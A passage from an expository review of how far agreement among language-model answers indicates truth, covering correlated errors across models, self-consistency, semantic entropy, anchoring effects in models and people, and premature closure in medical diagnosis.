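Later philosophers asked whether the coherence of a set of reports, meaning how well they fit together, is in general a sign of truth. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is more likely to be true, even when the reports come from independent, equally reliable witnesses and the two sets were equally probable beforehand. Erik Olsson reached a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005). He also argued that agreement lends no support unless each report has some credibility of its own and the reports are at least partly independent. A model's explanation and conclusion fail the second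 condition even when they agree, since one run produced both.

### How independent different models are

Models from different companies are more like Lewis's witnesses than repeated runs of one model are. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports the most favourable recent evidence for trusting their agreement. Four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each answered every problem once without seeing the others' work. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, all four agreed on 85%, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On 60 harder problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, all four agreed on 16, all correctly.

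On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all four models also gave the same wrong answer on only 6 questions, or 3%. But they agreed unanimously on only 26, so a user who trusted unanimous answers would have been wrong on 6 of 26, or 23%. Liu found that two of the six were right answers in a form that the marking program did not recognise, which leaves 4 of 26, about 15%. One of those four is better described as a shared convention than a shared mistake, because every model gave a chemical energy per mole where the reference answer gave it per gram.

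The marking may have been harsh in general. The panel's overall accuracy on GPQA was only 37%, while Ding measured 58% and 63% for two Claude models, one of them Sonnet 4.6, on 48 questions from the same test. The errors Liu describes also look like free-text answers, although GPQA is normally multiple choice.

Unanimous errors in mathematics were uncommon, but they did occur. Liu reports none in 530 problems, although the paper's results table gives a rate of 0.4% on MATH-500, or about two problems in 500. On a set of 674 olympiad problems, the rate was 4%, or about 27.

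This method suits mathematics for the same reason that agreement among Lewis's witnesses is stronger evidence when there are 100 suspects. A numerical problem has unlimited possible wrong answers, so two models that make different mistakes will seldom give the same one. Models are far more likely to match by accident on multiple-choice questions. Liu's panel was unanimous on 48% of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options per question, and 30% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

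Liu also found that errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families. By the formula above, any number of runs of one model is equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent voters, and any number of models from different families is equivalent to at most about 2.1. Using models from several companies instead of one helps only modestly.

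Mixing models can still improve accuracy on hard problems. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a vote over 32 runs of Qwen3-235B got 43% right, and a vote over the four models, with one run each, got 70%. Some of that gain came from adding stronger models. When Liu compared panels whose members were equally accurate, mixing models still added 12 to 17 points on these problems, but almost nothing on the 2025 AIME problems or on GPQA. On the 2024 problems, agreement between runs of one model also separated the questions a panel got right from those it got wrong better than agreement between different models did.

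A larger panel did less well on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* took a majority vote of its 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and found that failing models usually picked the same wrong option. The vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper concludes that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. A user who didn't know would have gained from the vote, because it beat 11 of the 15 models and the average model scored about 75%.

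*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers many more models. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors. Models with different company names may not be independent either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

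Some of this overlap comes from the questions rather than from how companies build models. A well-written wrong option looks plausible, so even models with entirely separate training would choose it more often than chance. The effect on a person relying on a vote is the same, because all the models answer a question with the same wording.

### How much one model's agreement with itself is worth

Ding analysed samples from 53 students on a graduate computing course. Each student wrote their own prompts and ran GPT-4.1 or its smaller versions fifty times per question, using questions from GPQA and AIME. The correlation between agreement and correctness never exceeded 0.6 and was lowest for GPT-4.1 itself, at 0.20 on GPQA and 0.31 on AIME. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's majority answer was right 48% of the time overall, and only four percentage points more often when at least 80% of its runs agreed.

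Ding's accuracies for GPT-4.1 are much lower than the ones OpenAI published. *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* (2025) reports 66.3% on GPQA, 18 points above Ding's figure, and 48.1% on the 30 AIME problems from 2024. Ding found 17% on AIME, but with a set of about 180 problems. The GPQA question sets are more alike, since the students who ran GPT-4.1 covered 182 of the test's 198 questions.

A gap this wide implies that the model could have done better than it did for the students. Their programming errors are probably not the main reason, because Ding reran 48 of the questions with one fixed prompt and again got 48%. A more likely reason is that the prompts didn't tell the model to reason step by step. With GPT-4.1 mini, adding that instruction cut the error rate among high-agreement answers on GPQA from 39% to 28%. The 48% error rate at high agreement therefore applies to GPT-4.1 with those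 prompts, and better prompts would probably lower it.

But if the prompts lowered the model's score by 18 points, they did so across all fifty runs, so the students could not have detected the problem from seeing that their runs usually agreed.

The order of the options was another shared cause. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of them. Part of the model's apparent confidence came from a preference for certain positions in the list. GPT-4.1 was also confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every student who ran it, whatever prompt the student had written. Ding acknowledges that a minority of those questions may have faulty reference answers.

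Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the answers had reached a consensus used 20 runs on average instead of 50, with no loss of accuracy. The rule worked because agreement predicts the next run's answer well, which is different from predicting whether that answer is right.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of option order on newer models. Jev is a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options without writing out an answer. The researchers tested two versions of Jev, twelve imitations by other developers and six ordinary language models. They gave each model 1,700 exam questions, asking each question eight times with the options in their original order and eight times with the options in varied orders.

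When the order was fixed, the imitations chose the same option all eight times on 92 to 100% of the questions. One of them, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, never changed an answer, so it would have scored perfectly on a test of repeatability alone, but 52% of its answers were wrong. When the order varied, it gave at least one wrong answer on 23% of the questions it had first got right.

Answers that stay the same in all eight orders deserve somewhat more trust. For the six language models, between 17.8 and 21.5% of these answers were wrong. For the two versions of Jev, 36.7 to 37.9% were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer in all eight orders on 81% of the questions and was right on 78.5% of those, compared with about 71% of all questions in the original order. Varying the order kept a fixed order from causing the agreement, but the training, the wording of the question and everything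 else in the prompt stayed the same and could still have caused it.

### Semantic entropy and stable errors

Counting matching answers is harder when they are whole sentences, because the same answer can take many forms. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, proposed a widely used solution. They sample several answers, about ten, and have a language model sort them into groups with the same meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If P(c) is the share of the probability that falls in group c, the semantic entropy is

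H = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

Ten answers that split by meaning into groups of five, three and two have an entropy of 1.03, using natural logarithms, while ten answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0. In random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer had the higher entropy about 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks. The other methods tested did worse.

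The method is aimed at what the researchers call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They state that it does not cover errors a model makes consistently, for example because its training data were false. In the traveller's case, "The last train leaves at 23:40" and "Your final departure is at twenty to midnight" fall into one group, so ten such answers have an entropy of 0, the lowest possible score. The method would treat the answer as among the safest a model can give, even if it were wrong.

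### A selected context as the common cause

The shared errors in these tests came mostly from training, because models learn from much the same text and pick up the same conventions and misconceptions. Others came from features of the prompt, such as the order of the options. None of the tests gave the models documents that somebody had selected. Selected documents can also lead models to the same errors, even when their training has nothing in common.

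In the Colombian study, two of the ten hardest questions asked about a government resolution, No. 368 of 2014, whose text the prompt did not include. All 15 models failed one of these questions, and only one model answered the other correctly. Better training might not have helped, because all 15 lacked the same document.

Liu gives a formula for the chance that a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer. In its simplest form, for M models, it is

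s^M × E[(1 − p)^M]

Here p is the probability that a model gets a particular problem right, E is the average over problems, and s is the probability that a model that errs picks the most popular wrong answer. In ordinary tests both factors shrink quickly as M grows, but in the traveller's case they don't. Because the notice is missing, p is close to 0, and because every competent model will read 23:40 from the page, s is close to 1. The chance of a unanimous error is then nearly 1, whether there are four models or four hundred.

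Her ten matching answers are still evidence that the context supports the answer. Models sometimes misread tables, but ten readings of 23:40 make it very likely that the timetable does give that time. The agreement doesn't show whether the railway has moved the train, because she would have received the same ten answers either way.

Asking another model to check the answer has the same limit. Aksu shows that a checker's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which it approves right answers divided by the rate at which it approves wrong ones. If a checker approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds by four. An answer with a 55% chance of being right rises to 83% after one approval and to 95% after a second from a similar checker, if the two checkers' errors are independent. Aksu also proves that no series of checkers that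 see the same evidence can do better than the best single decision based on that evidence. A second model could catch a misreading of the timetable, but it could not supply the notice. The same limit applies to panels of model judges that read one file and to majority votes over a feed chosen to mislead.

Looking at the reasons behind the votes can help when the runs disagree. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) arranged the written reasoning of several small models as a tree, found the points where it branched, and had another model judge which branch had the better evidence. This beat majority voting by about three percentage points on average. On arithmetic problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it recovered the right answer 65% of the time. The method can't help when every run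 has read the same incomplete page and reached the same conclusion, because the tree then has no branches to compare.

Changing the context between runs addresses the problem more directly. In the worked example, five unanimous runs were right 88% of the time because they all read the same context. If each run instead drew its own context, with an independent 80% chance of a sound one, the runs would be independent, each with an accuracy of 0.76. The figure of 99.7% would then be correct, and a large majority would almost never be wrong.

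Separate searches do not guarantee that kind of independence. Five models could each search for antidepressant trials and read different papers, but all five would be drawing on the same one-sided set of published trials.

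## How a number or claim in the context anchors a model's answer

A single item in the context, even one that is not evidence, can lead several models to the same wrong answer, just as a one-sided set of documents can. An anchor is a number or claim that appears early or prominently and pulls a later judgement towards it. For example, a first diagnosis can anchor a doctor, and an earlier score can anchor a model that grades other models' work. Most experiments use numbers because their pull on an estimate is easy to measure.

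The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

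People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the other saw the same numbers in descending order. The median estimate was 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

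### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out a way to measure the effect. One group estimates a set of quantities without any anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of its estimates then become the low and high anchors for other groups. The anchoring index compares how far the estimates moved with how far apart the anchors were:

index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

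For the wheel of fortune, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) uses the same name for a ratio that falls, rather than rises, as anchoring gets stronger. The ratio is the distance between the estimate and the anchor divided by the distance between the true value and the anchor. A model that repeats the anchor scores 0, and a model that gives the true value scores 1. An index of 0.2 in one paper can therefore describe the same behaviour as an index of 0.8 in another.

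### Irrelevant numbers, useful numbers and one-sided evidence

The wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any movement towards its number is an error. A colleague's estimate does carry information, and a reader who is unsure should move some way towards it. If the two estimates are independent and neither person tends to be too high or too low, the best weight for the colleague's number is

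w = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (colleague's error)²]

where each error is the typical size of that person's mistakes. Suppose the reader's estimate is 100, the colleague's is 150, and the colleague is typically out by 20. A reader who is typically out by 10 should give the colleague's number a weight of 0.2 and answer 110. A reader who is typically out by 40 should give it a weight of 0.8 and answer 140.

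A reader who follows this rule will have an anchoring index of w, because high and low numbers shift the estimate in the same proportion. The index should therefore be 0 for someone who knows the answer and close to 1 for someone who knows nothing about it, even though neither reader is biased.

One-sided evidence causes a different error. In the example from Enke's experiment, the four visible numbers averaged 130, while all six averaged 106.7. Each visible number was genuine and deserved some weight, but anyone who averaged only those four would answer too high. A reader can correct for the wheel of fortune by ignoring it, but to correct for missing numbers, she needs to see them or know how the visible ones were chosen.

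### When models anchor

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 100 questions. For 60 of them, the model first made a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then gave a number. The other 40 came with an irrelevant statement. One prompt included the statement that a slot machine had stopped on 114, followed by a question about how much a pelican weighs. The researchers usually ran each version of a question 100 times. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced a statistically significant difference in answers and the index was above 0.4.

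The models anchored on 22% to 61% of the questions. Larger models generally anchored less often than smaller ones, and the two that reasoned at length before answering anchored least. Comparisons affected most models more than stray numbers did. GPT-4o, for example, anchored on 37% of the comparison questions and 13% of those with stray numbers. These figures probably overstate how often models anchor in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues looked for questions that brought out the effect and whose answers models were unlikely to know.

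The result also depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with different prompts, anchors, questions and rules for handling outliers into 2,430 defensible set-ups. The anchoring index ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher who ran many set-ups and published only a few could conclude either that models anchor much as people do or that they don't anchor at all.

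Much of the variation may come from what the model already knows. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B on familiar facts and on invented quantities, whose values it could not have learned. The median anchoring index was 0.000 for the familiar facts under all six versions of the prompt, and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities. Bose puts the figure for people at about 0.49. Telling the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring did not reduce the effect.

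Knowledge seems to protect people less from anchoring. In *What have I just done?*, anchors influenced people's estimates of their own recent behaviour as much as their estimates of other people's behaviour.

Bose's results suggest that selected context matters most on subjects the model's training covered least. If a pasted document gives the wrong capital for Australia, the model can check it against its training. It can't do that for a company's unpublished sales figures or an event that happened after its training ended, so whoever chose the documents largely determines the answer. People often supply documents because the training didn't cover the subject, so many selected contexts will contain claims the model can't check.

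However, the results on invented quantities do not show that the model is biased. The anchor was the only information in the prompt about the quantity, and under the weighting rule, a reader with no prior knowledge should score close to 1. Bose gives equal weight to this explanation and to bias. To distinguish them, researchers would need to ask questions on which the model has partial knowledge, which Bose has not yet done. The model also rejected an implausibly small anchor on 3 to 4% of the invented items and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

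Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, came closer to separating them by changing the stated source of the number. For 50 factual questions, the high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low one was the true value divided by 1.5. One prompt attributed the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator, and another attributed the same anchor to a reliable reference source. Jhang's index uses ratios instead of differences. If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and 67, and a model that answers 120 after the high anchor and 90 after the low one scores ln(120/90) / ln(150/67), or 0.36.

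A random number deserves no weight, even when a model has little information about the answer. Qwen3-8B, a small model, still had an index of about 0.95 with random numbers, which is hard to explain as sensible use of information. The index for gpt-oss-120b was only 0.04. Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1-sol and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash because they had already answered too many of the questions correctly in a trial run.

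### Position and order

Wu and colleagues argue that models which write text one token at a time inevitably favour early information. Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the first token can influence everything that follows. Tokens draw on each other through a mechanism called attention. Suppose each token divides one unit of attention evenly among itself and all earlier tokens. In a text of four tokens, the first receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08 units, in each layer of the network, and the last receives a quarter of a unit.

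The paper tested this by placing an anchor in each position of an eight-sentence context and giving the texts to twelve older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Earlier anchors had more effect. In a second experiment, 289 people saw an anchor either before or after some background information. The earlier anchor again had more effect, with an average score of 0.51 compared with 0.68 for the later one, on an index where lower scores mean a stronger effect. The paper reports a standardised difference of 0.52, within the predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but the averages and spreads it gives imply a difference of about 0.8, above that range.

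The paper also claims to prove that anchoring is unavoidable in these models. It argues that some information about the anchor always reaches the point where the model produces its answer. But that doesn't mean the answer must move towards the anchor, and Bose's median of 0.000 on familiar facts suggests that it often doesn't.

Averaging a model's results over every possible order of the documents would, in principle, remove order effects. Ten documents have 3,628,800 orders, so in practice one would average over a random sample. By Wu and colleagues' formula, 2,500 random orders would reduce the remaining error in a probability to about 0.01 in the worst case. Averaging gives every document an equal share of the early positions, but it doesn't change which documents were selected.

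### How an anchor affects the scores inside a model

Several researchers have looked for the parts of a model that produce these effects. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2025) studied GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that tends to choose the first option in multiple-choice questions. They reduced this tendency and improved the model's accuracy by intervening inside it.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tested numerical anchors on 100 estimation questions from an existing collection of anchoring experiments. They gave each question nine possible answers, including the true value, a low anchor and a high anchor. For one question, the true answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. The anchored prompt began with an irrelevant sentence that mentioned a slot machine and the number 15 or 49. The control prompt was identical, except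 that a string of Xs with the same number of tokens replaced the number.

The researchers then compared the raw scores that the model gave to two of the options:

m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

If m is 4 with the Xs and 1 with the number 49, the anchor has reduced the gap by 3. The model converts scores into probabilities exponentially, so this divides the odds of the correct option against the anchor option by about 20. On average, m fell in all four models tested, for both high and low anchors. The falls ranged from 0.12 for low anchors in Llama-3.1-8B to 7.10 for high anchors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. High anchors raised the Qwen model's expected answer by 20% of the range of options, which would be about seven days in the example, and the corresponding Llama model's by 2%.

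Owusu and colleagues then looked for the connections that carry this change, meaning the links through which the model's many components pass information to one another. They estimated how much each connection contributed to the fall in m and ranked the connections. They then ran the control prompt, keeping the control values only in the highest-ranked connections and substituting values from the anchored prompt everywhere else. If m returned from 1 to 3.7 in the example, the chosen connections would account for 2.7 of the 3 points, or 90% of the effect.

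Sets of connections chosen this way recovered the effect much better than sets of whole components. High and low anchors shared about two thirds of the top 5% of connections, and connections chosen for one direction worked almost as well for the other, so a model seems to process both kinds of anchor in much the same way. There were larger differences between models, with most of the effect coming from earlier layers in the Llama models than in the Qwen models. Further training also changed which connections mattered. In Qwen2.5-7B, its own top 5% recovered 92% of the effect of low anchors, but connections chosen from the instruction-trained version recovered only 29%. A correction designed for one version of a model might therefore fail on another.

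The study tested only four models on multiple-choice questions, all of them small by current standards at 7 to 8 billion parameters. The results also depended on the number of options. The instruction-trained Qwen model moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of the questions when there were nine options, but on 2% when there were two.

Because the method measures scores, it can detect an anchor that weakens a model's preference for the correct answer without changing the answer it gives. Rerunning the model might not reveal this, since it could give the same answer every time. An answer that withstands an anchor is also not necessarily right. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them in which models kept their answers when they were confidently wrong and changed them when they were unsure, even if those answers were accurate.

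An anchor's measured contribution to an answer is also an unreliable guide to how far it moved that answer. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, divided prompts into four parts, one of them the anchor, and scored the possible answers with every combination of parts present or absent. The anchor's contribution was the average difference it made across these combinations. In six small models, high anchors mostly raised the expected answer, but they did not always raise the anchor's measured contribution. A tool that highlights the passages in a file with the largest measured contributions could therefore miss the one that moved the answer.

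### Attempts to reduce anchoring

Instructions and other common remedies reduce anchoring at best. Huang and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried eliminated it, and that reasoning before answering helped most.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested reasoning in price negotiations between two models. In some runs, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. The buyer scored 1 if it paid its target price and 0 if it paid the most it should accept. A high opening price lowered every buyer's score. The researchers then compared two ordinary models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, with two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, and in some runs told the buyer about the seller's tactic.

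| Buyer | Loss when not told of the tactic | Loss when told of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Without the warning, reasoning helped QwQ but not o1. With the warning, o1 lost half as much and QwQ lost nothing. In one apartment negotiation, GPT-4o and o1 each played a buyer who had been warned about the tactic. The buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller opened at $2,850. GPT-4o agreed to pay $2,400, and o1 agreed to pay $1,950.

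An opening price is a less clear case of anchoring than a slot machine's number, because it is some evidence of what the seller might accept. The buyers' reports were also a poor guide to how well they had done. In 32 of the 50 negotiations that the researchers read closely, GPT-4o reported being more satisfied with the anchored deal, although the agreed prices were higher.

Another possible remedy is to ask for several estimates. Jhang asked models for five in one response, each with a weight, and calculated the weighted average. With the random numbers, this reduced Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. Jhang presents these as descriptive results, not confirmed effects. The five estimates are also not independent, since the model writes each one after reading the previous ones and all five follow the same anchor.

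The method had mixed effects on other tasks too. In one, Jhang told the models that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been close to 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's average error by about 11 percentage points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4. In a later experiment, asking for weights raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 points. Applying the weights to estimates the model had already given changed the error by only 0.05 points, so the increase came from asking for the weights rather than applying them.

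Asking again in the same conversation could introduce a new anchor, because the model's first answer becomes part of the context. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models grow more confident over five turns as they build on their own answers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became about three percentage points less confident. The samples were small, and stated confidence doesn't show whether later answers stayed close to the first.

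### Anchoring as a rational use of limited resources

Tversky and Kahneman described mental shortcuts such as anchoring as economical and usually effective, even though they lead to predictable errors. Falk Lieder and colleagues developed this idea into a mathematical account in *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2018). In it, a person starts from the anchor and improves the estimate through small adjustments. Each adjustment takes time and effort, and later ones improve the estimate less. Eventually the improvement is too small to justify the time and effort, so it makes sense to stop even though the estimate is still too close to the anchor.

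A simplified example shows the trade-off between effort and error. Suppose a person starts from an anchor 40 away from the best estimate, each step removes a quarter of the remaining gap, and the effort of a step is as bad as an error of 2. The first step removes 10. The sixth removes 2.4 and is just worth taking, but the seventh would remove only 1.8, so the person stops after six steps with an error of about 7. If the effort of a step were only as bad as an error of 0.5, the person would take eleven steps and finish with an error of about 1.7.

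The account predicts that people who care more about accuracy should anchor less, which seems to conflict with the wheel of fortune experiment, where payment did not reduce anchoring. Lieder and colleagues show that their model can reproduce this result. Motivation reduces anchoring more when people start from their own number than when an experimenter supplies one, and this difference is one of ten known features of anchoring that the model explains.

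Wu and colleagues extend this account to language models. It fits the finding that models often anchor less when they reason for longer, although a longer answer is not necessarily a series of adjustments away from an anchor. The account also implies that the available information limits what further reasoning can achieve. In the example, more steps bring the person closer to the best estimate that information allows. If somebody has removed half the evidence, that estimate may be wrong, and longer reasoning may only make a model more likely to reach it.

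### From numbers to selected documents

The number experiments are fairly good evidence that changing a single item in the context, such as a selected document, can change a model's answer, and that the change can be largest when the model has little knowledge of its own. Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests with whole documents also support this, since most models relied on an untrustworthy document when they had nothing better.

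Anchoring experiments provide much weaker evidence about how models deal with selection. They add something to the context, whereas selecting evidence usually means leaving some out. None of these experiments held the evidence pool fixed and changed the rule for choosing from it. Documents also contain reasons, sources and qualifications, which could make a model more cautious or more easily persuaded than a bare number would.

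A model that ignores irrelevant numbers may still accept selected evidence. In Jhang's experiment, gpt-oss-120b gave almost no weight to numbers from a random generator, but in Bose's, its answer nearly matched the anchor when it had no other information. The traveller's timetable is more like the second case, because the 23:40 on her page is relevant and comes from the railway. A model that had learned to ignore random numbers would not necessarily ignore that time.

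## Premature closure in medicine and in language models

The traveller could have found the railway's notice if she had kept looking, but she stopped once she had a time to plan around. Doctors call this premature closure, which means settling on a conclusion before gathering enough evidence or considering the alternatives. Unlike anchoring, which is about how far an early number or claim pulls a judgement, premature closure is about when the search stops. This matters when evidence has been selected, because further searching is often the only way to find what somebody left out.

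### One patient and three hospital doctors

Suppose a woman with long-standing heart failure becomes short of breath. Her family doctor sends her to hospital with a note that reads "probable worsening heart failure", but he doesn't mention the swelling and pain he noticed in her left calf. Swelling in one calf can be a sign of a blood clot in the leg. If a piece of the clot travels to the lungs, it causes a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal condition that can also cause breathlessness.

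Suppose that of 100 patients who arrive with a note like this, 90 have worsening heart failure and 10 have an embolism. One calf is swollen in 5% of the patients with worsening heart failure and 45% of those with an embolism, which is 4.5 patients in each group. A doctor who had only the note would put the chance of an embolism at 10%, while a doctor who also knew about the calf would put it at 50%.

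The emergency doctor reads the family doctor's note, agrees with it and writes "worsening heart failure", leaving out the word "probable". A ward doctor reads both entries and asks the woman whether she has been taking her tablets. A cardiologist reads all three entries and raises the dose. The three hospital doctors agree, but their agreement adds almost nothing to the family doctor's opinion, because they all relied on his note. Each was right to think heart failure was likely, given the evidence they had. But any of them could have examined her legs, which several models reading one file could not do.

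Several errors can combine in a case like this. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (Prakash, Bihari et al., 2017) defines four of them separately: anchoring, confirmation bias, premature closure and search satisfying. Clinicians also speak of diagnostic momentum, when a diagnostic label is treated as more certain as it passes from one clinician to the next.

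| Error | What goes wrong | In the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An early detail pulls the judgement too far | The emergency doctor gives the note more weight than a "probable" deserves |
| Confirmation bias | Someone seeks or accepts only evidence that fits | The ward doctor asks about tablets but not about pain in the legs |
| Premature closure | Someone accepts a diagnosis without considering reasonable alternatives | Nobody examines her legs or orders a scan for clots |
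| Search satisfying | Someone finds one diagnosis and doesn't look for a second | If she has both conditions, the team treats only her heart |
| Diagnostic momentum | A label gains certainty without new evidence | The word "probable" disappears after the first note |

The family doctor's omission made heart failure look more likely than it was. The others could have corrected that but didn't, because of premature closure.

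### How often doctors stop too soon

The best-known figures come from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005). The researchers collected 100 diagnostic errors from voluntary reports, hospital quality checks and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, then read the records and, where possible, interviewed the doctors. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. Seven cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the researchers identified 548 contributing factors, about six per case. System problems, such as poor communication, contributed to 65 of the 100 cases and cognitive problems to 74, so 46 must have involved both. Premature closure was the most common cognitive problem.

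These figures do not measure how often premature closure leads to an error, because the sample contained only errors and left out cases in which a doctor stopped just as early but was right. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, which makes it easier to see what the doctor should have considered.

Prakash and colleagues studied both correct and incorrect diagnoses in 70 simulated emergencies, in which 25 Australian doctors in their first year after graduating treated a mannequin with actors playing the rest of the team. Two specialists watched the recordings and found premature closure in 55 sessions (79%). The doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions but not in the other 13, so at least 42 of the sessions with premature closure ended in a correct diagnosis. Premature closure is a fault in how someone reaches a conclusion, and the conclusion may still be true.

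The study also found that closure was more common in sessions with anchoring. Some of that link probably comes from the questionnaire, because one of the two questions the specialists used to rate closure asked whether the doctor tended to "anchor" on a salient feature early on.

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) is the main source on real decisions at a large scale. It uses the records of 108,019 patients with heart failure who came to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments short of breath between 2011 and 2018. Triage staff write down the reason for the visit before the doctor sees the patient. They mentioned heart failure for a few thousand of these patients, and for the rest they recorded the breathlessness without it. Doctors were about a third less likely to test for a pulmonary embolism when the note mentioned heart failure.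 Yet over the next 30 days, embolisms were found at the same rate in both groups, which suggests that doctors found some of them late.

Every patient in the study did have heart failure, so the triage notes were true. A true and relevant statement was enough to reduce the search for alternatives.

The study was observational, however, and the review site JournalFeed points out that 44% of one group had an earlier hospital admission for worsening heart failure, compared with 26% of the other. Nobody knows why triage staff mentioned heart failure for some patients, but they probably didn't do so at random. If they mentioned it when a patient looked like a typical case, some of the drop in testing was justified. The equal rates of embolism count against this explanation but don't rule it out.

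Part of Ly's advice, in a statement from UCLA Health, was that the people who write the notes should avoid anchoring their colleagues. JournalFeed disagreed, arguing that triage staff should provide the information and that doctors need to respond to it better. People who test language models similarly disagree about whether to blame whoever selects the evidence or the model that reads it.

There is less evidence on diagnostic momentum. *Three Cases of Biliary Disease Presenting With Chest Pain* describes a patient who arrived at a Japanese hospital labeled "suspected ACS" (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart). Heart tests were negative. The patient later returned through a Tokyo ambulance network for heart emergencies, which reinforced the label before a new examination began. The tests were negative again, and the focus on the heart helped delay the diagnosis of a bile duct problem.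 The paper calls this framing bias. A few such cases can show that a label may persist from one visit to the next, but not how often it does harm.

### Whether closure is a cause or a consequence

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe closure directly by timing how long people read. They gave 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates twelve written cases based on real patients. Each case had three versions, one without a distracting detail, one with it at the beginning and one with it at the end. For example, the history in a case of liver cirrhosis mentioned an old operation for prostate cancer, and the judges attributed the answer "recurrent prostate cancer" to that distraction. The students read the history, physical examination and laboratory results on separate screens, and the software timed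 each one.

| Version of the case | Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Share of answers matching the distraction | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distracting detail | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 seconds |
| Detail at the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 seconds |
| Detail at the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 seconds |

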